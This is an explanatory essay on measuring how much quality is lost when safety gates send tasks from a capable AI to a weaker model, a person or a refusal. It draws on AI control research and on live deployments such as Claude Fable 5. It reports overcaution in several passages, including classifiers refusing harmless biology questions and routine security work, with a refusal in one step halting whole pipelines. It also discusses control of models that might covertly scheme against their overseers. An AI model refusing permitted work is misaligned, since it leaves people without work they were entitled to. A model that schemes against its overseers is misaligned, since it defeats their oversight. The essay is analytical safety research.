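# Measuring the usefulness cost of deferring from a capable AI to a safer fallback

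## What is traded when a capable AI hands a task to a safer one?

In AI, deferral means that a system passes some of a model's work to another model or a person, or refuses it. Developers use deferral to save money and to make strong models safer to run. When the goal is safety, a capable model does most of the work, but the people who run it do not fully trust it to act safely. A check called a gate scores how risky each task or output looks, and any case that scores above a threshold goes to a fallback, which is usually weaker.

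Handing a task to a safer AI makes the system safer but usually loses some quality of work. How often the system defers is easy to count, but that number alone doesn't measure how much quality is lost.

### One coding task, followed both ways

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, to fix a bug and deploy the fix. The agent writes the fix, but the deployment command fails a preliminary check, and the agent prepares to rerun it with an option that skips the check. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists an action like this among those its gate should block, because the command could affect infrastructure that other people share.

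If the score is below the threshold, the command runs. If the check was faulty, the bug is now fixed and the programmer has lost no time, but if the check had found a real fault, that fault is now in a live service. If the score is above the threshold, the command does not run and the fallback takes over the task. A weaker model may read the check's output, repair the fault and deploy properly, or it may fail to understand the output and leave the bug in place. No service has broken, but the programmer may have less than the capable model would have delivered.

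Usefulness is the average value of the whole system's work, whichever model did it. For coding, the share of tasks solved is a reasonable proxy. The usefulness cost of deferral is the usefulness of the capable model acting alone minus that of the system with deferral. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 and that the less capable Opus 5.5 scores 45.5%. If Opus 5.5 took over every task in that benchmark, the usefulness cost would be 3.6 percentage points. It would be 7.6 points on a second coding benchmark, FrontierSWE v2, and 25.5 points on a simulated robotics benchmark. On one rating of knowledge work, Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher than Fable 5.2. These scores are averages, so deferring any particular task may lose a lot of usefulness or none.

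Harm needs a separate scale from usefulness, because deleting a database is a different kind of failure from leaving a bug unfixed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a harm scale from 0 to 10 that the company used to grade coding sessions. A fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, rates a 0. Deleting rows from a production database rates a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code rates a 10. A second scale records how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which separates damage the user ordered from damage the agent caused on its own initiative.

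The deferral rate is the share of cases that go to the fallback, and coverage is the share left to the capable model. Both depend on what counts as a case, which can be a task, a request, a single step or a whole session. A rate means little without its unit, because one session may contain hundreds of steps. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that at least 95% of early sessions with Claude Fable 5 ran entirely on that model's own responses, which is coverage by session.

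An operating point is the threshold at which the operator sets the gate, together with the deferral rate, usefulness and harm that result. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another, as Anthropic's coding gate shows. Its first stage is a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking, and its second stage reasons about whatever the first flags. Anthropic found that the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' real work, and let through 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a separate set. With both stages running, the gate blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but let through 17% of dangerous ones. The comparison is imperfect because the two settings differ in how much the gate reasons as well as in how cautious it is. The dangerous set also held just 52 actions, so 17% is about nine of them, and the true rate could be a good deal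 higher or lower. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed dangerous action does compared with a needless block, which the error rates don't measure.

### A weaker model, a person or a refusal

How much usefulness is lost depends on the kind of fallback. A weaker model still attempts the task, so the loss is the difference between its attempt and the more capable model's. A refusal gives the user nothing, so it loses the most wherever the weaker model would have done decent work. It is also the least likely to go wrong, because the system takes no action that could, for example, delete files. Live services use both kinds. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a flagged request may go to a less capable model or be declined, depending on its subject and the customer's settings.

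A person is the hardest fallback to assess. People are slow and their attention is scarce, and evidence from coding agents suggests they are also less safe than one might expect. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated gate blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

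This evidence is somewhat weakened because the company was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose. Manual approval also did worse in a second comparison, of real sessions that a safety system had already flagged. Of the sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those under the automated gate. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Even allowing for these limitations, a person who approves prompts by habit (users of Claude Code approve 97% of them) is a poor fallback. The decline over a session also means that a person probably reviews each case less well if the gate calls on them often, so the deferral rate affects the quality of the fallback.

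The same gate can also lead to different fallbacks at different times. When Claude Code's gate blocks an action, the capable model can first try a safer route, so a mistaken block leads only to a retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to step in. If the agent has no user interface, there is no person to ask, so the software ends the process, which amounts to a refusal. Counting every block in a log as a deferral would lump together a few seconds' delay and an abandoned task.

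### The same pattern in older engineering

Engineers paired complex components with simple backups long before language models existed. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove that a fast one is. They run the fast program, allow it only to rearrange the items in the list, and quickly check that its output is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one does the job. The result is correct either way, and only the speed varies.

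Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. The general design is called the Simplex architecture, and it consists of a high-performance controller, a high-assurance fallback, and a decision module that switches between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that the fallback guarantees safety "potentially at the cost of performance". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that incorporate large general-purpose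 models.

The Simplex architecture uses a verified safe controller as its fallback. A system that hands coding tasks from one language model to a weaker one also switches to a fallback, but it lacks Simplex's safety guarantee, because nobody has proved the weaker model correct and no quick test establishes that an arbitrary code change is harmless. Its operators therefore have to measure both harm and usefulness.

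Simplex guards against faults, whereas AI control research plans for a capable model that may work against its overseers. CSET's *AI Control* describes this research as getting useful work even from agents that intentionally misbehave. It therefore reports safety and usefulness together, because either number alone is easy to make look good. For example, Redwood Research's *AI Control* counts an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage even when badly misaligned, so a model that is never allowed to act would count as controlled despite doing no useful work.

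### Cost-saving cascades run the other way

Most published work on deferral between language models aims to save money rather than improve safety. In a cascade, as *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) describes it, every query goes first to a small, cheap model. If a confidence score suggests that the answer is right, the user gets that answer. Otherwise the query goes to a larger, more expensive model. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) credits FrugalGPT, an early cascade, with cost reductions of up to 98%. Cascades can also be more accurate than a single model. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) found that, across five benchmarks, two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points of accuracy.

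When a capable AI hands a task to a safer one, the fallback is normally the weaker model, so deferral tends to lower quality in exchange for safety. Intuitions from cascades will mislead readers about the direction of the quality change, because the fallback in a cascade is the stronger model, and deferring to it costs money and tends to raise quality.

The deferral rate is also less informative in the safety setting. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) points out that a cascade's monetary cost and delay are linear functions of its deferral rate, but its error rate is not. Anyone who knows the two models' prices and the deferral rate can therefore calculate the monetary cost. In the safety setting, the main loss is in quality, which cannot be calculated from the deferral rate alone. Bouchard observes that passing a query on improves accuracy only where the first model is wrong and the later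 answer is right. By the same reasoning, a deferral for safety loses a solved task only where the capable model would have succeeded and the fallback fails.

The two kinds of gate also detect different things. A cascade's gate is meant to flag answers that are probably wrong, so with a good score it hands over the queries where changing models is most likely to help. A safety gate is meant to flag danger, which need not correlate with difficulty. The risky tasks might be routine ones, such as deleting old files, that the weaker model does just as well, or they might be the hardest in the queue, for which the operator wanted the capable model.

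### Why the price affects how much safety gets bought

Operators don't defer every task to the safer AI, as they could if safety were all that mattered. The usual explanation is what Buck Shlegeris calls the safety-usefulness tradeoff model, in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In this model, a developer is willing or able to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. There are then two ways to get more safety. Researchers can develop measures that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or someone can persuade or pressure the developer to give up more.

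If the fallback model improves at the tasks it receives, the operator can lower the threshold for deferring and send it more borderline cases for the same total loss of usefulness. A more accurate gate also helps, because it defers fewer harmless tasks.

Control researchers at Redwood define safety as how well things go if the capable model is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing its own goals, and usefulness as how well things go if it is not. Another option is to measure usefulness as speed. A safety measure might then reduce usefulness as much as a 20% slowdown in everything the developer does. Developers may well accept only a small loss. CSET notes that companies racing for the next breakthrough while computing power is scarce can find it hard to justify any added cost to their research.

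*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* makes the more hopeful argument that the cost of safety need not be spread evenly across tasks. It claims that fewer than 1% of tasks carry catastrophic risk, so a developer could reserve expensive, very safe agents for those and keep the average cost low. This is meant to answer the standard objection that a company that spends heavily on safety will lose out to one that does not. The arithmetic seems right if a gate can find the 1%. If the gate has to defer 20% of tasks for the developer to be confident of catching the dangerous ones, much of the saving disappears.

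Making AI safety cheaper does not guarantee safer systems. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* asks users to imagine a breakthrough that makes alignment cheap for many AI systems, yet some years later deployed systems are just as risky as before. Users can explore how this could happen with the app's underlying model of competition, which *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* credits to Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues. For example, a developer who gets a better gate can keep usefulness the same and reduce harm, or can raise the threshold until harm returns to its previous level and take the whole gain as usefulness.

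Shlegeris says the tradeoff model fits a developer who shares the safety advocate's beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. It also fits one who will accept changes up to some total cost and lets well-informed staff choose them. It fits badly when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. A company answering to employees who haven't thought the issue through will pick whatever placates them at the lowest cost. One answering to outside risk assessors will pick measures those assessors can defend to their audience. Lawmakers may specify measures in advance, partly because inspectors can verify them. Usefulness cost still helps predict what a company adopts in these cases, but how easily outsiders can understand or check a measure may matter more. Shlegeris thinks these cases are plausibly the more important ones. A legal cap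 on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would in theory restore the efficient tradeoff, but Shlegeris thinks such a rule is unlikely.

Under either kind of pressure, someone has to judge whether a gate is worth the loss in usefulness. The deferral rate is often the first number they will have, but they need to know more than how often the system defers.

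## Why can two systems with the same deferral rate lose different amounts of usefulness?

Two systems that each defer one task in ten can lose very different amounts of usefulness, depending on which tasks they hand over.

### The cost identity

We can assign a value to each model's work on a task, such as 1 for solved and 0 for unsolved. The gap on that task is the capable model's value minus the fallback's. When the gate defers a task, the system gets the fallback's value instead of the capable model's, so it loses the gap compared with using the capable model alone. It loses nothing on tasks the gate leaves with the capable model.

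The total loss is therefore the number of deferred tasks times their average gap. Dividing by the number of all tasks turns the total loss into the usefulness cost and the number of deferred tasks into the deferral rate:

*usefulness cost = deferral rate × gap on deferred tasks*

In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) prove this identity for models that defer to human experts, though they state it as a gain in accuracy. It is exact for any set of test tasks, however small. They point out that evaluations normally report only the accuracy of the whole system, which combines how often it defers with how much each deferral changes accuracy.

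The same identity holds for harm. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) study routers that pick a model for each request. A router's excess harm over one fixed model equals the share of requests it sends to other models times the average difference in harm on those requests.

A second form of the identity starts from the average gap over all tasks, which is often easier to find because developers publish benchmark scores for both models. Mark each deferred task 1 and every other task 0. The usefulness cost is the average, over all tasks, of this mark times the gap. The average of a product always equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance, and the average of the marks is the deferral rate. So:

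*usefulness cost = deferral rate × average gap over all tasks + covariance between deferral and the gap*

The first term is what the system would lose if it deferred tasks at random. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses random deferral as a baseline, since expected accuracy then moves in a straight line from one model's score to the other's as the deferral rate rises. For example, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are 7.6 points apart on FrontierSWE v2, so deferring a random 5% of tasks would lose about 0.4 points.

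The covariance corrects for which tasks the gate defers. It equals the deferral rate times the difference between the average gap on deferred tasks and the average gap on all tasks. It is positive if the gate tends to defer tasks where the capable model's advantage is larger than average, and negative if the advantage on those tasks tends to be smaller.

Researchers in medicine and marketing use the same quantity to judge rules for deciding whom to treat first. In *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021) compare the average benefit among the people a rule ranks highest with the average benefit among everyone. The difference is zero if the rule's score doesn't predict benefit. They also warn that the people at highest risk don't always benefit most, since some patients are too sick for a treatment to help.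 A safety gate has the same limitation because it ranks tasks by apparent danger, not by the gap in usefulness between the capable AI and the fallback.

### A thousand tasks and three ways to defer a hundred

Suppose that, out of 1,000 tasks, the capable model solves 800 and the fallback solves 500, an average gap of 30 percentage points. Three systems each defer 100 of these tasks, so each has a deferral rate of 10%.

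| What the system defers | Capable model would solve | Fallback solves | Solved tasks lost | Covariance (points) | Whole system solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy tasks | 95 | 90 | 5 | −2.5 | 795 |
| 100 random tasks (average) | 80 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 770 |
| 100 hard tasks | 70 | 10 | 60 | +3.0 | 740 |

Random deferral loses 10% of 30 points of usefulness, or 3 points. The gate that defers easy tasks loses 0.5 points, because the gap on those tasks is 5 points. The gate that defers hard tasks loses 6 points, twelve times as much.

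Replacing the fallback with a refusal reverses the order. The gap on a deferred task is then whatever the capable model would have achieved, so the gate that defers easy tasks now loses 95 solved tasks and the one that defers hard tasks loses 70, even though the gates and their deferral rate haven't changed. An operator who picks a gate while a weaker model is the fallback, and later switches to refusals, may therefore end up with the gate that loses more.

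### When deferral costs nothing, or helps

Deferring leaves usefulness unchanged if the fallback does as well as the capable model, on average, on the tasks it receives, and increases usefulness if the fallback does better. This can happen even when the fallback is clearly the weaker model overall.

In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), one model answered 92.7% of questions about research articles correctly and the fallback answered 87.5% correctly. When the system deferred the 10% of answers the first model was least confident in, accuracy rose to 93.4%. That gain is about eight answers out of 1,218, and the paper gives no confidence interval for it, so it may be due to chance. Deferring a random 10% would instead have lowered accuracy by about half a point.

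Gains are larger when people are the fallback and designers train the gate to find the cases that people handle better than the model. Palomba and colleagues tested such systems on four real datasets. On everyday images, with about 10% of cases deferred, people were 26.5 points more accurate than the model on those cases, which raises the whole system's accuracy by about 2.7 points. People also did better on the deferred cases in hate-speech detection and chest X-rays. On pictures of galaxies, however, the model classified better than people, and deferring more than about 30% of cases reduced accuracy.

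Deferring can also raise accuracy on some kinds of cases and lower it on others within the same system. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a chain of models that look for false statements in AI output. The strongest model defers the cases it is least confident about to other models. Deferring 20–30% of cases gave the best accuracy for three types of false statement, but every deferral rate tested lowered accuracy for another type.

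### Why risk gates tend to pick expensive tasks

Some of the signs of danger that a gate looks for also mark the tasks on which the capable model is most valuable.

The simplest reason is task length. Suppose a gate wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, independently, and one flag sends the whole task to the fallback. It will defer about 10% of ten-step tasks but 87% of 200-step tasks. Suppose also that the capable model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and the fallback 99%, and that any mistake ruins the task. The capable model's success rate is then about 9 points higher than the fallback's on ten-step tasks, but about 68 points higher on 200-step tasks (82% versus 13%). So the gate mostly defers the tasks where deferral loses the most usefulness. These numbers are illustrative, and the gap shrinks again on tasks of several thousand steps, where both models nearly always fail.

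Difficulty can have a similar effect. In the evidence-inference test, deferring the least confident half of the answers lowered accuracy by 5.0 points, about twice the 2.6 points that random deferral would lose. Deferring the least confident 10% of answers helped slightly, but the fallback was about 14 points less accurate on the next 40%. With half the answers deferred, the system was barely better than the fallback alone. Bhatti and Vaddina found a related pattern in simulations, where the extra harm from moving a request away from the best single model grew from 1.6 to 33 points as requests became riskier.

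Specialist content is a third reason. *TRACE* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, attributes most false alarms to monitors that confuse security vocabulary, such as "webshell", with real violations. Security engineers use such words all day, so a gate with this flaw will defer much of their work and very little of anyone else's. If the fallback is also weak in security, the gap between it and the capable AI on deferred tasks will be well above average. Biology has had the same problem. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology.

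Deferring risky tasks doesn't always lose much usefulness, since risky tasks can also be routine ones. But false alarms are common. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors concerned safe runs. Deferring a safe run loses whatever usefulness the capable AI would have added over the fallback and prevents no harm. The false alarms often had scores similar to those of the true ones, so an operator can't remove them just by raising the threshold.

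### Costs that success rates leave out

Two systems that solve the same number of tasks can still differ in how much they inconvenience their users, most obviously through delay. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in each reviewer's earlier period to 13.5 hours in the later one, while comments per review fell by 22% between their first and latest reviews. Yu and colleagues suspect growing backlogs rather than slower reading, though they can't rule out changes in when agents submitted their code. If backlogs are the cause, each deferral to a person also delays the ones behind it.

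Interruptions affect even the tasks that the gate never defers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that frequent approval requests prevent a user from starting a large task and walking away. The user has to stay available for the whole session, whether or not a request comes. Anthropic later reported that Team and Enterprise users who adopted its automated gate submit about 25% more code changes for review. That figure may overstate the benefit, since the most productive users could also be the most eager to adopt it.

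A system also loses usefulness when it takes up reviewers' time and attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that most thought coding agents reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. Asking less often can also create work, because someone may have to fix what an agent did on a wrong assumption.

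Reviewer fatigue also links the two factors in the cost identity, because a higher deferral rate tires the reviewer and so widens the gap. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a similar effect on safety, with a reviewer who is fully reliable for the first 25 cases and then gets steadily worse. In the simulation, 42% of dangerous actions got through when the gate sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer, and 57% got through when it sent every action. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, which Turan has not measured in people, but it illustrates how doubling the deferral rate could more than double the loss of usefulness.

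A refusal can prevent more work than the request it blocks. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) note in *RefusalBench* that one refusal in a multi-step protein-design pipeline stops every later step. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of a refusal, about 40% of runs will not finish. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that repeating the same refusal in a conversation leads users to either escalate or stop interacting. The log then contains a few refused requests but not the rest of the work the user would have done.

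The deferral rate doesn't count requests that users have learned not to make. Suppose a service gets 1,000 requests a week, 100 of them about biology, and defers 50 of those. Its deferral rate is 5%. If the biologists leave, the rate falls to zero, even though the service now does none of their work. Users can also avoid the gate instead of the topic. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. The deferral rate may then fall because the system has become less safe, rather than because the gate has improved.

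### Is the deferral rate a good enough proxy?

Using the deferral rate can still be reasonable. Any log contains it, whereas measuring the gap requires knowing what the capable model would have done on tasks it never finished. Some of the other burdens of deferral, such as reviewing time, also depend mainly on the number of deferrals. If each one takes a reviewer six minutes, both gates in the 1,000-task example use ten hours of reviewing, even though one loses 5 solved tasks and the other loses 60.

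Changes in usefulness within a single system can also come from changes in its deferral rate. When Bhatti and Vaddina tuned their router to depart less often from its default model, the tuning changed the share of requests moved rather than the difference in harm on each one. An operator who adjusts one gate slightly, with the same fallback and mix of tasks, can probably use the deferral rate as a guide to how much usefulness changes.

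Comparing systems by deferral rate requires that they have a similar gap on deferred tasks. If the gaps are equal and positive, the usefulness lost is exactly proportional to the deferral rate. The gaps can be less similar if the aim is only to rank two systems. A system that defers 2% of tasks loses less usefulness than one that defers 10%, unless its gap is at least five times as large. In the 1,000-task example, the gaps differ by a factor of twelve, so the gate that defers hard tasks would have to cut its deferrals from 100 to about 8 to lose as little usefulness as the other.

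Real systems often fail this condition. The evidence-inference tests include a second model that also deferred 10% of its answers to the same fallback, though with a different limit on input length. Its accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.9%, while the first model's rose slightly. Dividing each change by the deferral rate shows that, on the answers each model deferred, the fallback was about 12 points worse than the second model and about 7 points better than the first. The condition can fail even for one system at two thresholds, since the first model's accuracy rose when it deferred 10% of its answers and fell when it deferred 50%. The mix of tasks also matters. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's fallback rate varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on one.

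Refusal rates have a similar weakness. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models matched biology prompts that differed only in the risk of the target. Grok 4.20 was best at refusing the risky prompts while answering the harmless ones, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

A very low deferral rate limits the loss of usefulness even when the performance gap between the capable AI and the fallback is unknown. If each task is either solved or not, deferring 0.5% of tasks can lower the share solved by at most half a percentage point. Deferring 10% could change that share by anything from a ten-point loss to a ten-point gain.

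## What have live fallback systems revealed about single rates?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began sending some customers' requests to a weaker model when a safety check flagged them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the better documented case because several outside evaluators measured how often it fell back to the weaker model and how much this changed its scores.

Fable 5, released on 9 June, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone by adding classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. It had set the classifiers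 to catch some harmless requests so that it could release the model sooner.

These gates guard mainly against misuse by users, so the classifiers look for dangerous subjects rather than signs that the model is pursuing its own goals. Opus 4.8 is the fallback because it can give an attacker less help, not because it is more trustworthy. In Anthropic's tests, the two models showed similarly low levels of misaligned behaviour. The classifiers' success against attackers therefore doesn't show how well a gate would contain a model working against its overseers. The usefulness figures apply better to that case, since a user who gets the weaker model's work loses the same amount whatever the reason for the fallback. But a gate built to catch such a model would probably flag different tasks, so the size of the loss could differ.

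### The same model at 5%, 8%, 35% and nearly 100%

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release and recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Most of the fallbacks were on science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Vals AI, another benchmarking company, got refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

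All of these figures can be right, including Anthropic's 5%. Advanced science is much more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use, and a session is a different unit from a task or a question.

The flags also depend heavily on subject. In a small self-published test, seconds0 put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 (36%). It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test had only 15 questions per subject, but the difference between biology and the three subjects with no blocks is very unlikely to be chance.

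Few users would therefore have experienced a fallback rate near 5%. A biology teacher would have got the fallback almost every time, and an economist almost never.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, seems to have a similar pattern. *Guardian False Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) collects complaints from users whose routine server administration, internal documentation or repository maintenance set off its safety checks. The most affected users were security professionals, infrastructure engineers and others whose legitimate work uses security vocabulary. These complaints can't be used to estimate a rate, because users who have no trouble don't file them. But when OpenAI introduced the checks, it warned in *Trusted access for cyber* that they might disrupt legitimate security work while it adjusted them, and it offered verified users a way around them. The average deferral rate falls when the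 most affected users verify themselves, just as it does when they leave the service.

### What counts as one case

A gate with an independent 1% chance of flagging each step, as in the earlier task-length example, flags at least one step in about 63% of 100-step tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The operator could truthfully report a deferral rate of 1% of steps or 63% of tasks. Conversely, if 5% of sessions contain a fallback and each session has 20 requests, only about 0.26% of requests trigger the gate, again assuming independent flags.

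In practice, flags cluster, because someone who asks one flagged question about viruses will probably ask another. Fewer sessions are therefore affected than if flags were independent, but each affected session has more flags.

At launch, Fable 5 had a further safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the model's system card (the document in which a developer publishes its safety tests), reports that the safeguard affected 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organisations. If every query were equally likely to be flagged, an organisation that sent 1,000 queries would have about a 26% chance of at least one flag. The 0.1% figure would fit such an even spread only if a typical organisation sent three or four queries. Unless most organisations hardly used the model, a few must have triggered the safeguard repeatedly, and 0.03% greatly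 understates how often it affected them.

The share of requests the fallback answers also depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that in Anthropic's own apps, the conversation stays on the fallback until the user switches back. Suppose the classifier flags only the tenth request in a conversation of 100, and the user never switches back. The classifier flagged 1% of requests, the fallback answered 91% of them, and 100% of sessions contained a fallback. The 91% is the relevant figure for usefulness, but a log of classifier decisions would show the 1%.

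Counting by user gives another rate, which depends on how the fallbacks are spread. Suppose that 5% of sessions contain a fallback and everyone has 20 sessions a month. If the fallbacks are spread at random, about 64% of users meet at least one that month. If they are fully concentrated, 5% of users meet one in every session and the rest never do. Concentrated fallbacks annoy fewer people but give those people a strong reason to leave. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

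OpenAI uses an even larger unit for developers who reach its models through the API, the interface for other companies' software. It acts when suspicious activity in a customer's traffic exceeds set thresholds. For GPT-5.3-Codex, released early in 2026, the penalty was temporary loss of access to the model, according to a company notice quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. One such decision can stop thousands of harmless requests, so a count of these decisions is not comparable with Anthropic's share of sessions.

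### Three ways to score a refusal

Evaluators of Fable 5 had to decide how to handle tasks that the model was not allowed to finish. They could count the fallback's answer, count the task as a failure or leave it out. The first two options each match what some customers experience. Anthropic's apps switch to Opus automatically, but developers who use the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

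Vals AI published scores under both rules. The June figures below are for Fable 5. The September figures are for its successor and come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Test | Fallback answers count | Deferred tasks count as failures | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, June | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 |
| GPQA Diamond, June | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 |
| Vals Index, September | 67.87% | 66.85% | 1.02 |
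| Terminal-Bench 2.1, September | 85.02% | 79.03% | 5.99 |
| SRE Bench, September | 22.90% | 10.69% | 12.21 |

The choice of scoring rule hardly mattered on the overall index in June, but it moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The difference between the two GPQA Diamond scores is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 38% of the questions, which can't be inferred from the overall index.

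Neither score gives the usefulness cost, which also depends on what the capable model would have scored alone. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a separate post about the models' capabilities, gives a GPQA Diamond score of 94% from Anthropic's own tests. If that is a fair estimate for the model without its safeguards, deferring about two-fifths of the questions to Opus 4.8 lowered the score by roughly one point, and refusing them lowered it by about 38.

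ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, is a more extreme case because the classifiers blocked all of its tasks for Fable 5. Zvi reports that Mythos 5 scores 84–93% on it and Opus 4.8 scores 79–88%. A 100% deferral rate therefore lowers the score by about 5 points if there is a fallback, but a developer without one gets no answers.

SRE Bench covers site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Fable 5.1 finished 67 of the 262 tasks by itself and solved 28 of them (42%). A fallback helped with the other 195, and the system solved 32 of those (16%). The lower rate could be due to the weaker fallback models, or the flagged tasks may have been harder. Separating the two explanations would require running Fable 5.1 on those 195 tasks with the gate switched off.

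Anthropic can make this comparison because its Mythos models are the Fable models with looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The difference of 5.1 points is probably the closest thing to a direct public measurement of usefulness cost in a live system, although it may be slightly low because Mythos 5.1 keeps some safeguards. In November, Anthropic reported 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a science benchmark. That gap of 0.7 points is well within the noise, because the standard error on that benchmark in September was around 4 points per model.

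Leaving out refused tasks can also change which model looks better. Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on the 917 tasks that both completed. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Tessl excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those refusals counted as zeros, Fable 5's average would fall to about 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would lead if it averaged more than about 32 on the 26 tasks.

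The rule for scoring interventions can even vary within one table of results. When Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with other models, it scored an intervention as zero on one computer-use benchmark, but on most others an Opus model finished the task.

### Switches in the middle of a task

A classifier may not trigger until the work is well under way. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench were refused on safety grounds and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable 5 still scored only slightly below Mythos 5 on almost every coding benchmark.

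LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes similar interruptions in biological data analysis. In most of its benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started work. The median one came after about 1,900 tokens (word fragments) and four commands, and in 40% of these cases the model had opened a file of biological data. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the data can trigger a switch even when the user's own words would not. An agent that reads more is therefore more likely to trigger one, which is one reason rates from short questions don't predict rates for long tasks.

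When a system switches models mid-task, both models contribute to the result. The fallback may benefit from a good plan that the capable model left behind, or it may struggle to understand half-finished changes. For these tasks, the fallback's value in the cost identity has to be the value of finishing what the capable model began. A benchmark score for the fallback starting from scratch could be higher or lower than that value. If the system refuses instead of switching, the earlier work is usually lost, and the customer still pays for the part already generated.

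*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) separately reported results for tasks that were switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. Opus 4.8 by itself passed 15.8% of the whole benchmark. The drop from 22.8% to 17.6% can't all be attributed to the fallback, because the classifiers mostly diverted science tasks and scores on this benchmark differ considerably by field. The paper suggests that scores differ partly because models get much more training on coding than on specialised professional work.

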